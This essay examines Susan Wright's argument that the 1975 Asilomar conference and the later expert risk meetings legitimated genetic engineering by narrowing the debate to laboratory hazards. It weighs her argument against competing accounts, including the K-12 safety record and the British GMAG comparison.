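# Susan Wright's "Legitimating Genetic Engineering" and the use of Asilomar as a model for AI self-governance

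## The 1975 conference and Wright's thesis about it

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Seven months earlier, a group of prominent scientists had asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, and the participants had to decide whether that work could resume and under what rules. They replaced the pause with safety conditions. Asilomar has since become the standard example of scientists governing their own field, and some people who want AI developers to set their own rules use it as a model.

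Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, criticized the conference in "Legitimating Genetic Engineering", an essay published in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine* in 2001, the year after a reunion for the conference's 25th anniversary. She argued that Asilomar and the expert meetings on risk that followed made genetic engineering acceptable by reducing the debate to technical hazards and leaving out the social questions. This account of the essay is based on Wright's other work and on scholars who discuss her, not on the essay's own text.

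### The feared accident

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The joining depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. A doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory isolated one of these enzymes, EcoRI, in 1972. It leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it fit together, even if they come from different organisms. A researcher can cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass on), insert a foreign gene and return the plasmid to a bacterium, which then copies the gene every time it divides. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, recounts that researchers hoped engineered bacteria would make drugs such as insulin. They also feared creating a disease by mistake.

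The fear became specific before EcoRI came along. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His plan would also have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he complained that Berg meant to put these genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut.

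A technician might then swallow some of the bacteria, since people still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a cotton plug as a barrier. The bacteria could settle and multiply in the gut, then spread to other people, carrying the tumour genes with them. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was. Early polio vaccine had accidentally carried SV40 into several million people, and by 1973 the available information suggested no change in their cancer rates. This was some reassurance about the virus, but it didn't show how its genes would behave inside a bacterium.

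### From Berg's postponement to the NIH guidelines

Berg put off the *E. coli* step in the autumn of 1971 and never went back to it. He went ahead with the rest, which, according to Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), was the part that really interested him and contributed to his Nobel Prize in 1980. This first act of restraint was therefore real, but Berg gave up fairly little. He then organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended at Asilomar in January 1973. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments.

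That changed in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, one of a series of informal summer meetings in New England. Boyer told the audience that EcoRI could splice DNA from different sources, and that two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics had already been joined. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the dangers, and they got about half an hour on the last morning. The participants who had not yet left voted to send the US National Academy of Sciences a letter asking for a study committee, and to publish it. *Science* printed the letter that September.

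The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues for a day at MIT in April 1974. Their letter came out in July with eleven signatures. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) set out the letter's four requests in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The signers asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that put DNA from animal viruses into plasmids or bacterial viruses. They asked scientists to "carefully weigh" splicing in other animal DNA. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee and draw up guidelines. They also called for an international meeting.

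The first request became known as the moratorium, and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed it. Cassata and de Chadarevian report, however, that in May 1975 Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's suspicion about it. The colleague suspected that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and would probably keep exploring them while urging their competitors to abstain. Weissmann did not vouch for this, but the suspicion was circulating at the time.

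Technical talks took up most of the time at Asilomar. Berg had the final say on the invitation list, and he had asked for scientists involved in the work. Containment made agreement possible. It means using physical barriers and weakened host organisms to keep engineered microbes from escaping or surviving. Secure laboratories were already familiar. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for the newer approach of designing bacteria and DNA carriers too weak to live outside the laboratory. Participants could now match the level of containment to their guesses about an experiment's danger, so they no longer had to choose between banning it and allowing it.

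On the last morning, Brenner asked for a show of hands on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Just before lunch, amid some commotion, Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the moratorium letter. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. The next day, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in 1976. They prohibited some research, required strict containment for other research, and allowed for the rules to be relaxed as knowledge grew.

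### The usual reading

The usual account is that scientists noticed a danger before it had hurt anybody, stopped, consulted one another and then bound themselves with rules. Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, gave this version for the twentieth anniversary. They said that strict guidelines were loosened as evidence came in, that researchers ran millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that Congress passed no restrictive law. *Pathogen Security*, an article on protecting the life sciences from misuse, draws the general lesson that biologists set a precedent for self-governance and avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, notes that people have often portrayed the 1974 letter as a unique case of voluntary self-restraint.

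The view of Asilomar as a model dates from the conference itself. On the first afternoon, before the participants had decided anything, Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told them that their meeting and their moratorium would serve as a moral precedent and a model for how science should handle such issues.

Much of this is true. The moratorium was unprecedented, and the people who called for it worked in the field and had something to lose. But the story tends to skip from February 1975 to years later, when the controversy was over. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH in the late 1970s and was not hostile to the scientists, describes the roughly five years in between, which included hearings, town meetings, bills in Congress and the states, and attempts to stop the research through the courts. It is also odd to count the absence of a law as a success without saying for whom. Berg and Singer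 openly list it among the ways scientists benefited from their own prudence.

### Wright and *Molecular Politics*

Wright had worked on the subject for two decades before the 2001 essay. In 1983 she wrote about recombinant DNA and biological warfare with Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had attended Asilomar, and in 1986 she published "Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?", a paper on how scientists reached consensus about the hazards. Her main work is *Molecular Politics* (Wright 1994), a history of nearly 600 pages that compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982. She used archives, government records, tape recordings of the conference, and interviews with scientists, politicians, industry executives and trade unionists in both countries. Cobb relies on her for the final session, where some participants repeatedly tried to add a statement that certain experiments should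 never take place, and Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore resisted.

Her method joins two ways of studying power. The first comes from a debate in political science about pluralism, the view that many groups compete over policy and that an observer can tell who has power by watching who wins. Critics of pluralism, such as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, replied that powerful groups often win earlier, by keeping a question from coming up for decision. At Asilomar, Watson and Cohen lost the votes to the cautious side, but the critics' approach also treats people as losers if their concerns never reached a vote. One example is the activist group Science for the People, whose open letter asking for public participation circulated on the third morning and got no formal discussion.

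The second way comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how an accepted way of talking about a subject gives some people authority and makes other people's concerns seem irrelevant. Interests explain who wanted the research to continue, while discourse, in this sense, explains why it became hard to object in any terms except those of laboratory safety. Wright argues that the conference set the pattern for later policy by treating the issues as technical and biomedical researchers as the natural people to deal with them.

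Wright concludes in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that social interests, rather than the resolution of technical problems, settled the controversy. Readers can doubt this and still learn from her. Interests are easy to find once an outcome is known, and the scientists who most wanted to resume work were often those who knew most about bacteria, so a conclusion that suited them could also have been correct. The thesis of her 2001 essay does not depend on this stronger claim and is easier to test without it.

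### Two claims

Wright's thesis has two parts. One is that the agenda was too narrow. This is a claim about framing, which means deciding which questions count as the issue and therefore who counts as competent to answer them. Brandt has found a small example. In February 1975 Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to ask, among other things, whether laboratories could produce human life entirely by themselves by 1980. Berg replied, "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference." The reply was accurate, but it also meant that a question on which Quade might expect to have a say had given way to questions about plasmids, on which he had none.

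Wright also argues that the narrowed process legitimated the technology, meaning that it led people to accept the work as proper, whether or not anyone had answered the objections to it. By August 1974, leading scientists had publicly asked everyone not to splice tumour-virus DNA into a bacterial plasmid, as in the kind of experiment that alarmed Pollack. Under the Asilomar statement, a laboratory could do such an experiment if it used a suitably weakened host and a secure enough room. Scientists had learned little more about the hazard in between, and Berg and Singer concede that the conference had few data to go on. The work became more acceptable because there was now an approved way to do it.

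Either part of the thesis could be true without the other. Perhaps the agenda was narrow, but people came to accept genetic engineering because it produced useful drugs and no epidemics, not because of the conference. Or perhaps the conference did help to legitimate the technology, but a broader one would have done so more thoroughly, since critics who have been heard find it harder to complain about the result. The agenda, invitation list and tapes can do much to settle the first claim. The second is much harder to show because it concerns cause and effect in public opinion and government.

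Legitimating a technology is also different from declaring it safe. The participants at Asilomar did not declare genetic engineering safe, and their rules assumed that some of the work might be dangerous. Strict rules can still legitimate a technology, because a laboratory that follows them has an answer for anyone who objects. So the severity of the guidelines and the absence of accidents do not refute Wright. A better objection is that, according to Fredrickson's chronology, public anger grew after Asilomar. One would not expect that if the conference had made the technology acceptable. This looks like a real problem for any version of the thesis that rests on those four days alone. Wright's version also includes the later expert meetings at Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot, and her 1994 book puts the word "legitimation" in a heading in its chapter on risk assessment, two chapters after the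 one on Asilomar.

Wright's thesis describes an effect of the process and does not require a plot, since the organisers could have produced that effect while thinking only about safety. Berg told the conference that those who signed the 1974 letter had not foreseen its impact and that the organisers had no experience of reaching a decision of this kind, which suggests that he was not carrying out a plan. But the participants were also concerned about appearances. After a panel of lawyers spent the third evening describing liability suits and government regulators, the scientists, according to Fredrickson, resolved to close ranks so that the world would see them finish what they had begun. At least some of them wanted both to protect the public and to keep control of their field, and probably saw no conflict between the two.

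## Which questions were left out, and why

### The argument before Asilomar

The charge that Asilomar's agenda was too narrow carries more weight because people had been asking wider questions for more than a decade before the 1975 meeting. In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Brandt traces this debate to a series of conferences on the future of mankind. The best known was a CIBA Foundation symposium in London in November 1962, which brought together 27 scientists, six of them Nobel laureates. The geneticist Hermann Muller promoted artificial insemination with sperm from men he considered superior. Joshua Lederberg, a pioneer of bacterial genetics, expected biologists to take control of human development, and by 1966 he was writing about cloning people and giving them genes from other species. West German critics compared these ideas with Nazi eugenics.

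In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the ethical, social and legal questions raised by the new biology. Lederberg and his Stanford colleague Arthur Kornberg testified against political control of research. In 1971 James Watson told a congressional panel that human cloning mattered too much for scientists and doctors to settle alone, and dismissed the belief that it was inevitable as "laissez-faire nonsense". One of the NIH's own advisory councils had met in 1970 to discuss designed genetic change. There the geneticist Arno Motulsky asked whether there should be a moratorium on research such as human cloning, though he thought a moratorium would be very difficult.

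Berg knew this debate firsthand. Fredrickson records that in 1970 Berg attended a dinner at Maxine Singer's home with Leon Kass, who soon published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology. Kass and Berg later exchanged letters about the conversation. In the summer of 1971, Berg presented his SV40 plan at a summer school in Erice, Sicily. According to John Lear's 1978 account, which Cobb quotes, about eighty people then drank beer and argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such work at all. Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards but had no chance to speak. Lear gets some facts wrong in the same passage, such as describing Francis Crick as a knight, so he may also have exaggerated the evening.

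In February 1975, Kenneth Quade pointed out in a letter to Berg that scientists including Watson and Kass had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political questions about genetic engineering that Berg was setting aside.

He had a case, though, because cloning a person would mean moving a cell nucleus into an egg, and splicing DNA into *E. coli* brought that no closer. Brandt points out that the younger molecular biologists who did the splicing wanted nothing to do with eugenics, and they understandably resented having to answer for it. But this defence is weaker for changing human genes, since a method for joining any two pieces of DNA was an obvious first step towards doing so. It doesn't work at all for weapons, because a weapons maker would be working with bacteria and viruses.

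### What the organisers ruled out

In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called biological warfare a very serious issue and recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for it, but then told the participants that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question." Cobb thinks Baltimore was reacting to a document that the conference's working group on plasmids had just produced. Richard Novick, a microbiologist who campaigned against biological weapons, chaired the group. Its members believed that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard, and they wanted the conference to call for a treaty against making engineered microbes for any military purpose.

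The clause did not appear in the draft that participants debated on the last morning. When someone asked why, Baltimore replied that the committee had left it out deliberately because opinion at the meeting was divided. Several people had told the organisers at length that it was a philosophical matter of the right to free inquiry. Berg then proposed a sentence to the effect that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available, and it passed with only a few dissenters. Novick's group had asked for a ban based on the purpose of the work, but Berg's sentence dealt only with containment. It did not mention the military, and it left open whether better containment might one day make the same experiments acceptable.

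Leaving weapons to governments was a sensible division of labour, but it probably wasn't the organisers' reason for leaving them out of Asilomar. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs the two events, with states dealing with biological warfare while scientists dealt with possible harm from the unknowns of their own research. Yet shortly after the conference, Baltimore remarked at another meeting that an international treaty would be a good idea. An official from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then rang to tell him that the 1972 convention already covered new weapons.

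Matthew Meselson could have told him sooner. Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had isolated the first restriction enzyme and had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Cobb found no mention of Asilomar in Meselson's papers, and apparently nothing in Berg's about Meselson possibly attending. Nobody has studied how Berg drew up his list, so leaving Meselson out may have been an oversight, though a strange one. His presence could have done little about the Soviet Union, which had already begun a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. The treaty didn't stop that programme, and a sentence from the biologists at Asilomar would hardly have stopped it either. The omission mattered more for how people at home understood the danger, which they came to see as an accident by well-meaning scientists.

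The Asilomar conference also left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, according to the historian Charles Weiner. He wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaigning website GMWatch, 2025).

The organisers' own papers show that the conference left little room for questions other than hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, list "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subject areas. In the programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), this area consists of Harold Green's talk on public policy and the lawyers' evening session. One lawyer was to analyse the responsibility of scientists and "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". Another would cover liability for injuries, and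 a third would explain how to turn guidelines into institutions. Ethics here mostly meant a researcher's duty to avoid hurting people by accident, and did not include the question of whether anyone ought to redesign people.

Farming is a less clear case. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on governing gene editing, notes that the conference did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because the scientists felt unable to assess the risks reliably. Patents and effects on farmers didn't come up either, and nobody attended from the developing world. Some of these omissions stand out only in hindsight, since engineered crops were still years away. But the programme included a speaker from Connecticut's agricultural experiment station in a slot on major problems that the technique could solve, so the conference apparently considered the potential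 benefits to farming without considering the risks of release.

### Plan, prudence or a divided room

In a recent email quoted in Simon Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, Wright calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" whose purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls. She writes that Berg and his committee therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions about future military, industrial and medical applications. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, and Wain-Hobson writes weekly essays for the group about risky virus research, so both have a present-day cause to promote. Her account is also only two sentences from an email rather than a documented argument.

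She doesn't say in those sentences why the exclusion was essential, but a plausible reason is that the NIH could attach conditions to its grants but had no such control over the army or a company spending its own money. If the participants had agreed that military or industrial use was the main danger, an act of Congress or a treaty would have looked like the right remedy, rather than voluntary rules from a research funder.

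The dates also fit this explanation, since Berg and his fellow signers had already asked the NIH for guidelines in July 1974. According to Fredrickson, an NIH observer attended the organisers' planning meeting that September, and the NIH was paying most of the conference's costs. By February, the participants had considerable influence over what the rules should contain but very little over who should make them.

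In his 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg gives a different account, of a conference of experts who would assess "the nature and magnitude of the risks" at a time when the dangers to health and the environment were unclear. The accompanying defence is that the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that experts could do something about. The participants had three and a half days, and Baltimore warned them at the start that there was nobody else to turn to if they could not reach a consensus. Berg and colleagues also justify the limited attendance as a way to get effective discussion and a frank analysis of the risks.

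The defence that the organisers chose topics by expertise does not easily explain why they left out weapons, on which they had Novick and could have had Meselson, but included legal liability, about which molecular biologists knew next to nothing. Lack of time is not much of an explanation either, since Novick's group had a paragraph ready. The programme also left long breaks on two afternoons, and participants used free time during the conference for unscheduled workshops on designing safer bacteria.

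Wright's account also has a problem with timing. If Lear is right about Erice, Berg already preferred to talk about health hazards in 1971, three years before he and his colleagues asked the NIH for guidelines. He therefore can't have adopted that preference to protect a decision nobody had made yet.

Baltimore gave a simpler explanation than either of these on the last morning. He said the weapons clause divided people and the organisers needed an agreement by lunchtime. Of the three explanations, only this one comes from a recording made at the time. It fits Wright's reading almost as well as a deliberate plan would, because an agreement about containment was what the NIH needed to write its guidelines.

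Wright and Berg can both be right if she is describing what the arrangement required and he is describing what he thought he was doing. They disagree only about intention, which letters or minutes from the autumn of 1974 could settle. A note from an organiser who feared that talk of weapons would bring in Congress would strongly support Wright, while a record of the committee dropping wider topics because nobody competent could speak to them would support Berg. The dates and the tapes support the view that leaving these questions out helped the NIH plan, but they don't show that the organisers left them out for that reason.

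Counting the historians who agree doesn't settle the matter either, because their agreement is less independent than it looks. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, points out that Wright, Cobb and many others drew on a collection of interviews and recordings that Weiner built at MIT. Leber also argues that Weiner, Wright and several colleagues helped to turn a local dispute over a Harvard laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a grander example of public participation than it was. This overlap matters little for establishing that the organisers excluded weapons, since Baltimore announced it to the whole room, but it matters more for claims about what they privately intended.

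### Whether the narrowing lasted

In the United States the policy agenda did narrow. Brandt finds that after Asilomar the debate shifted from how far anyone should go in altering human nature to laboratory accidents, regulation and the public's role in decisions, although the public's role was an addition to the agenda. Critics who accepted safety as the subject could still object to the people in charge of it, as Senator Edward Kennedy did when he complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing so in private.

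The organisers of Asilomar controlled its programme, but the older fear persisted among people outside the committees. In March 1977 protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum on regulating the research and chanted "We shall not be cloned".

West Germany shows this more clearly. Between 1975 and 1978, officials and scientists there negotiated safety guidelines much like the American ones, largely in private. In 1978, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain. Once doctors could fertilise a human egg outside the body, they could in principle alter its genes, and much of the West German public came to see recombinant DNA, cloning and embryo research as a single subject. Feminists, churches and trade unions joined the debate.

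Molecular biologists protested that these were separate things. In 1979 Peter Starlinger, a geneticist at Cologne, distinguished risks that one can state clearly and test from risks out of science fiction. Brandt finds it ironic that eminent scientists had written the science fiction themselves in the 1960s. In 1984 the West German parliament set up a commission on the social and economic opportunities and risks of gene technology, so the official agenda had widened again within ten years. Asilomar had little to do with this. The memory of Nazi eugenics and the strength of the anti-nuclear movement probably contributed far more.

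Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees a general pattern in which self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later. *CRISPR Democracy* describes how this might happen. Scientists narrow the questions to the risks they know best, which obliges everyone else to defer to them, and then treat people who raise other questions as if they had failed to understand the science. On this reading, the later fight over genetically modified crops, with its boycotts, wrecked research plots and import restrictions, was the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed.

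This persuasively describes what people were arguing about, but it explains less well why they were so angry. The fight was also about Monsanto and international trade, and a broader meeting in 1975 would not have prevented those disputes. The criticism of Asilomar as a model for democracy doesn't depend on that explanation, though. The organisers chose the 134 people from research, government and industry who attended alongside 21 journalists. Those participants may have been the right people to judge a weakened bacterium, but they had no particular standing to decide which questions everyone else should ask.

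Even participants in the 1975 conference accept that its agenda was deliberately narrow. In February 2000, one of the four non-scientists who had attended brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar, where they discussed with historians, ethicists, social scientists and government officials whether the same outcome would still be possible or desirable. In an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, the convener reports a consensus that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited the questions to safety. The convener doubts that scientists could or should repeat this, because a group that they dominate is now too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle wider issues.

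This is one person's summary, given years later during an argument about editing human embryos, so it may be tidier than the discussion was. The reunion also covered a wider range of topics than the original conference. Lemaux (2000, *Agricultural Biotechnology*) spoke there about the past and future of engineered crops. Still, if the summary is fair, the reunion's participants conceded the main fact behind Wright's first claim a year before her essay appeared, though they thought the narrowing was why the conference had succeeded and she thought it was the problem.

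A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried the broader approach. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, its lead organiser, told the audience that the organisers meant the meeting to address criticisms of the 1975 one. About 300 people came, including conservationists, bioethicists and lawyers. Wain-Hobson, citing a report in *Science*, complains that they reached no consensus on most of the subjects they discussed, including dangerous pathogens and engineered bacteria on farms. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who attended both meetings, thought the 2025 one lacked "a really clear agenda".

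Participants at the reunion seem to have been right that a broader agenda makes agreement harder. Yet the 2025 participants agreed to draw a line against biological weapons, which Baltimore had kept out of the 1975 statement because the subject would divide the participants, though by 2025 a treaty had banned such weapons for fifty years.

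## How expert risk assessment made the technology acceptable

The first large public confrontation over recombinant DNA came in the spring of 1976, when plans for a laboratory at the University of Michigan led to a two-day forum that drew more than 600 people. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that Susan Wright, then on the faculty, raised the issue there. She later wrote a history of the controversy, and her part in it probably left her with some sympathy for the critics.

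The three expert meetings on risk are central to Wright's account of how this opposition weakened. She covers them in the *Molecular Politics* chapter "Defusing the Controversy".

### Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot

The NIH held the first meeting, on enteric bacteria, which live in the gut, in Bethesda, Maryland, on 31 August 1976, two months after it issued its guidelines. The second took place in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and Sherwood Gorbach, a specialist in infectious diseases, reported its conclusions to the NIH. The main question was whether foreign DNA could turn *E. coli* K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics. Researchers had cultured the K-12 strain from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world had used it ever since. The third meeting, at Ascot in England from 27 to 29 January 1978, was a joint workshop with the European Molecular Biology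 Organization on experiments with the genes of animal, plant and insect viruses.

The experts on K-12 were different from those who had dominated Asilomar. Fredrickson recounts that at Asilomar the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked members of the working group on plasmids to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. The later discussions of K-12 corrected this weakness by drawing on specialists in infectious disease and epidemics.

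Their argument was roughly that a gut bacterium can cause an epidemic only if it can survive the stomach, compete successfully with the bacteria already in the gut, damage its host, and leave in large enough numbers to infect somebody else. These abilities depend on many genes working together, so adding one gene to K-12, which had grown feeble after decades in laboratories, would not restore them all. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* gives an evolutionary version of the argument: a successful organism needs a reasonably balanced set of genes, so random combinations from distant species are rarely fit. Experiments also provided some support. Anderson and a colleague had found that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and in the cases researchers checked, the unmodified parent bacteria outcompeted the engineered ones.

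Much of this was available in 1975. According to Fredrickson, the plasmid group's report at Asilomar already contained calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Two years later at Falmouth, experts dismissed the hazard on the basis of similar deductions. This makes it hard to argue that anyone invented the reasoning to suit an industry. It also means that new evidence cannot fully explain the change of mind.

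### What the answer left open

At Asilomar, another working group had listed three ways animal or plant DNA in bacteria might be dangerous. The bacteria might make something toxic, they might become more virulent or spread to new habitats, or the DNA might enter the cells of a plant or animal and change them. The finding about epidemics mainly addresses the second danger. A bacterium too weak to spread could still harm the person who swallowed it, and material in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) gives the example of *E. coli* producing insulin in the human gut. A dying bacterium might also pass its plasmid to a hardier one. The Ascot workshop considered part of the third danger, but only for viruses.

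In December 1979 a Harvard microbiologist on the NIH's advisory committee complained to Fredrickson that nobody had yet addressed many of the questions raised at Falmouth. Disabled strains had survived better than predicted in human volunteers. Researchers had not tested whether plasmids could move into anaerobes, the main bacterial inhabitants of the gut, and *E. coli* had lasted longer than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on bench tops. The microbiologist acknowledged that most of his peers disagreed with him, and longer survival does not mean that a strain can cause disease. But his list is good evidence that informed people still had specific, testable doubts several years after the expert meetings.

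### From a finding about one strain to general reassurance

Gorbach wrote to Fredrickson about Falmouth on 14 July 1977. Ten days later, the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The full papers were not published until 1978, as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, so for months outsiders could read the conclusion but not the data. In October 1977, one of the scientists who had called for the moratorium wrote that he had changed his assessment of the risks, citing virtually unanimous agreement among experts that foreign DNA could not make K-12 infectious. The reassurance sounded broader than the evidence, which covered one strain and one kind of danger.

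Congress was considering a law at the time. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all the research and recommended new legislation. A House subcommittee held twelve days of hearings that year. For a while a bill seemed almost certain to pass, but by mid-1978 the effort had stopped.

Scientists and universities had worked hard for this. Fredrickson, who headed the agency that wrote the rules, congratulated one scientist on a letter to Senator Alan Cranston and urged further efforts against what he called a "hurricane of political action". In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), a patent administrator at the University of Minnesota thanked a government patent lawyer for news of the bills and wondered which one deserved their efforts. Wright has a section on "Biomedical Research as an 'Affected Industry'", and the phrase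 seems fair, since the researchers behaved much as any trade does when facing regulation.

The order of events fits Wright's mechanism, but it doesn't show that Falmouth caused the bills to fail. Congress fails to pass most of the bills it considers, several versions of these were competing, and the scientists would have lobbied against them anyway. The expert finding probably made the lobbying easier, because a senator could drop the subject without seeming careless.

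The controls were then loosened in stages. Fredrickson writes that nobody substantively relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978. The revised guidelines of January 1979 greatly eased the containment requirements for K-12, and a note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes this to a growing realisation that putting foreign DNA into the strain did not create the environmental hazards scientists had feared. In September 1979 the advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 work from the guidelines, including the requirement to register experiments with a local safety committee.

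As written, the NIH's rules stayed fairly close to what the experts had found. The NIH relaxed the rules for K-12, the strain the experts had discussed, and still prohibited, among other things, making certain toxins, releasing engineered organisms and growing more than ten litres of culture without special justification. But about 80 per cent of the experiments under the guidelines used K-12, so even an accurately reported, narrow finding was enough to relax the rules for most of them.

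### Who wanted the controls to fall

Wright attributes the outcome to the interests of governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public. Commercial interest was present by 1969, when Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed using bacteria to mass-produce human hormones. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar. Berg knew about the effort. Employees of Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended Asilomar. In 1976, Boyer's commercial plans led to the founding of Genentech.

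Stanford defended its patent partly as a way to control the technology's use and keep it safe. Yi finds little evidence that such control worked. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Companies also had access to the officials. Fredrickson met about 30 industry representatives on 2 June 1976, three weeks before the guidelines came out, and they were reluctant to promise to follow the rules. Wright cites minutes of an October 1978 meeting between the NIH's parent department and the drug manufacturers' association, two months before the department released the relaxed version of the guidelines. However, officials writing rules for an industry would have met its representatives in any case.

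The timing suggests that different interests mattered at different stages. When the experts met at Falmouth in 1977, Genentech was about a year old and had nothing to sell. University researchers had far more to lose, since their careers depended on experiments that were waiting to begin. Commercial pressure is a much better explanation for the further dismantling of controls during the "cloning gold rush", which Wright dates to 1979–1982. Her account includes the interests of both groups, which makes it stronger as history but harder to test.

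### The British comparison

Britain offers a better test because it had the same bacteria and scientific journals but a different committee. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which advised on British experiments, included trade union representatives of laboratory workers because British unions had more political influence than American ones and were already concerned about hazards at work. In Wright's comparison, British and American policy differed from 1976 to 1978, then became similar again as pressure for deregulation and fear of falling behind other countries overcame the union members' reservations.

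If science alone had dictated policy, the two countries should have had much the same rules throughout. The difference supports Wright's view that it matters who sits on the committee. Unions represented people who would breathe in or spill the bacteria, and knowing that an epidemic was unlikely was not enough for these people.

The convergence between British and American rules is harder to interpret. Competition would have pushed Britain to loosen its rules once the Americans relaxed theirs, but so would an honest reading of the new findings about K-12, which British scientists also knew. The two countries were also not independent cases, since Cassata and de Chadarevian describe a history of shared rule-making across the Atlantic, including a standing European committee on recombinant DNA that was active from 1975 to 1980. GMAG also spent part of 1977 and 1978 developing a new scheme from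 Sydney Brenner, so it was rethinking its technical approach just before the rules changed.

Which explanation is right depends on why the union members gave way. The objection to Wright is much stronger if the evidence persuaded them, but she is right about Britain if they kept their doubts and lost the argument over jobs and exports. She favours the second explanation, which is plausible given how much British governments worried about industrial decline, but a few recorded changes of mind among the union members would weaken her account considerably.

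### The safety record

An obvious objection to Wright's account is that the controls were relaxed because the dangers did not appear. Within about four years of the first warnings, supporters could point to more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and no sign of harm to people or the environment. They also argued that similar combinations of genes arise in nature. If this is right, the evidence was already enough to relax the controls without pressure from the interests Wright describes.

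It is a serious objection, and the later record has made it stronger. But 250 investigations were not many. If each counts as an independent trial, 250 without harm are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with harm in about 1.2 per cent of cases. Researchers had also done this work under containment, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen without it. Harm that took years to develop would not have shown up yet. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied the controversy and served on a citizens' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, noted that the board wanted a national registry of laboratory workers for this reason.

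Wright replies that the technical problems were still unresolved when policy changed, so they cannot explain the change. This goes a little too far, because officials never have complete knowledge and a finding can justify a decision without removing every doubt. The case for easing the rules on K-12 was reasonable in 1979, particularly since the NIH could have tightened them again.

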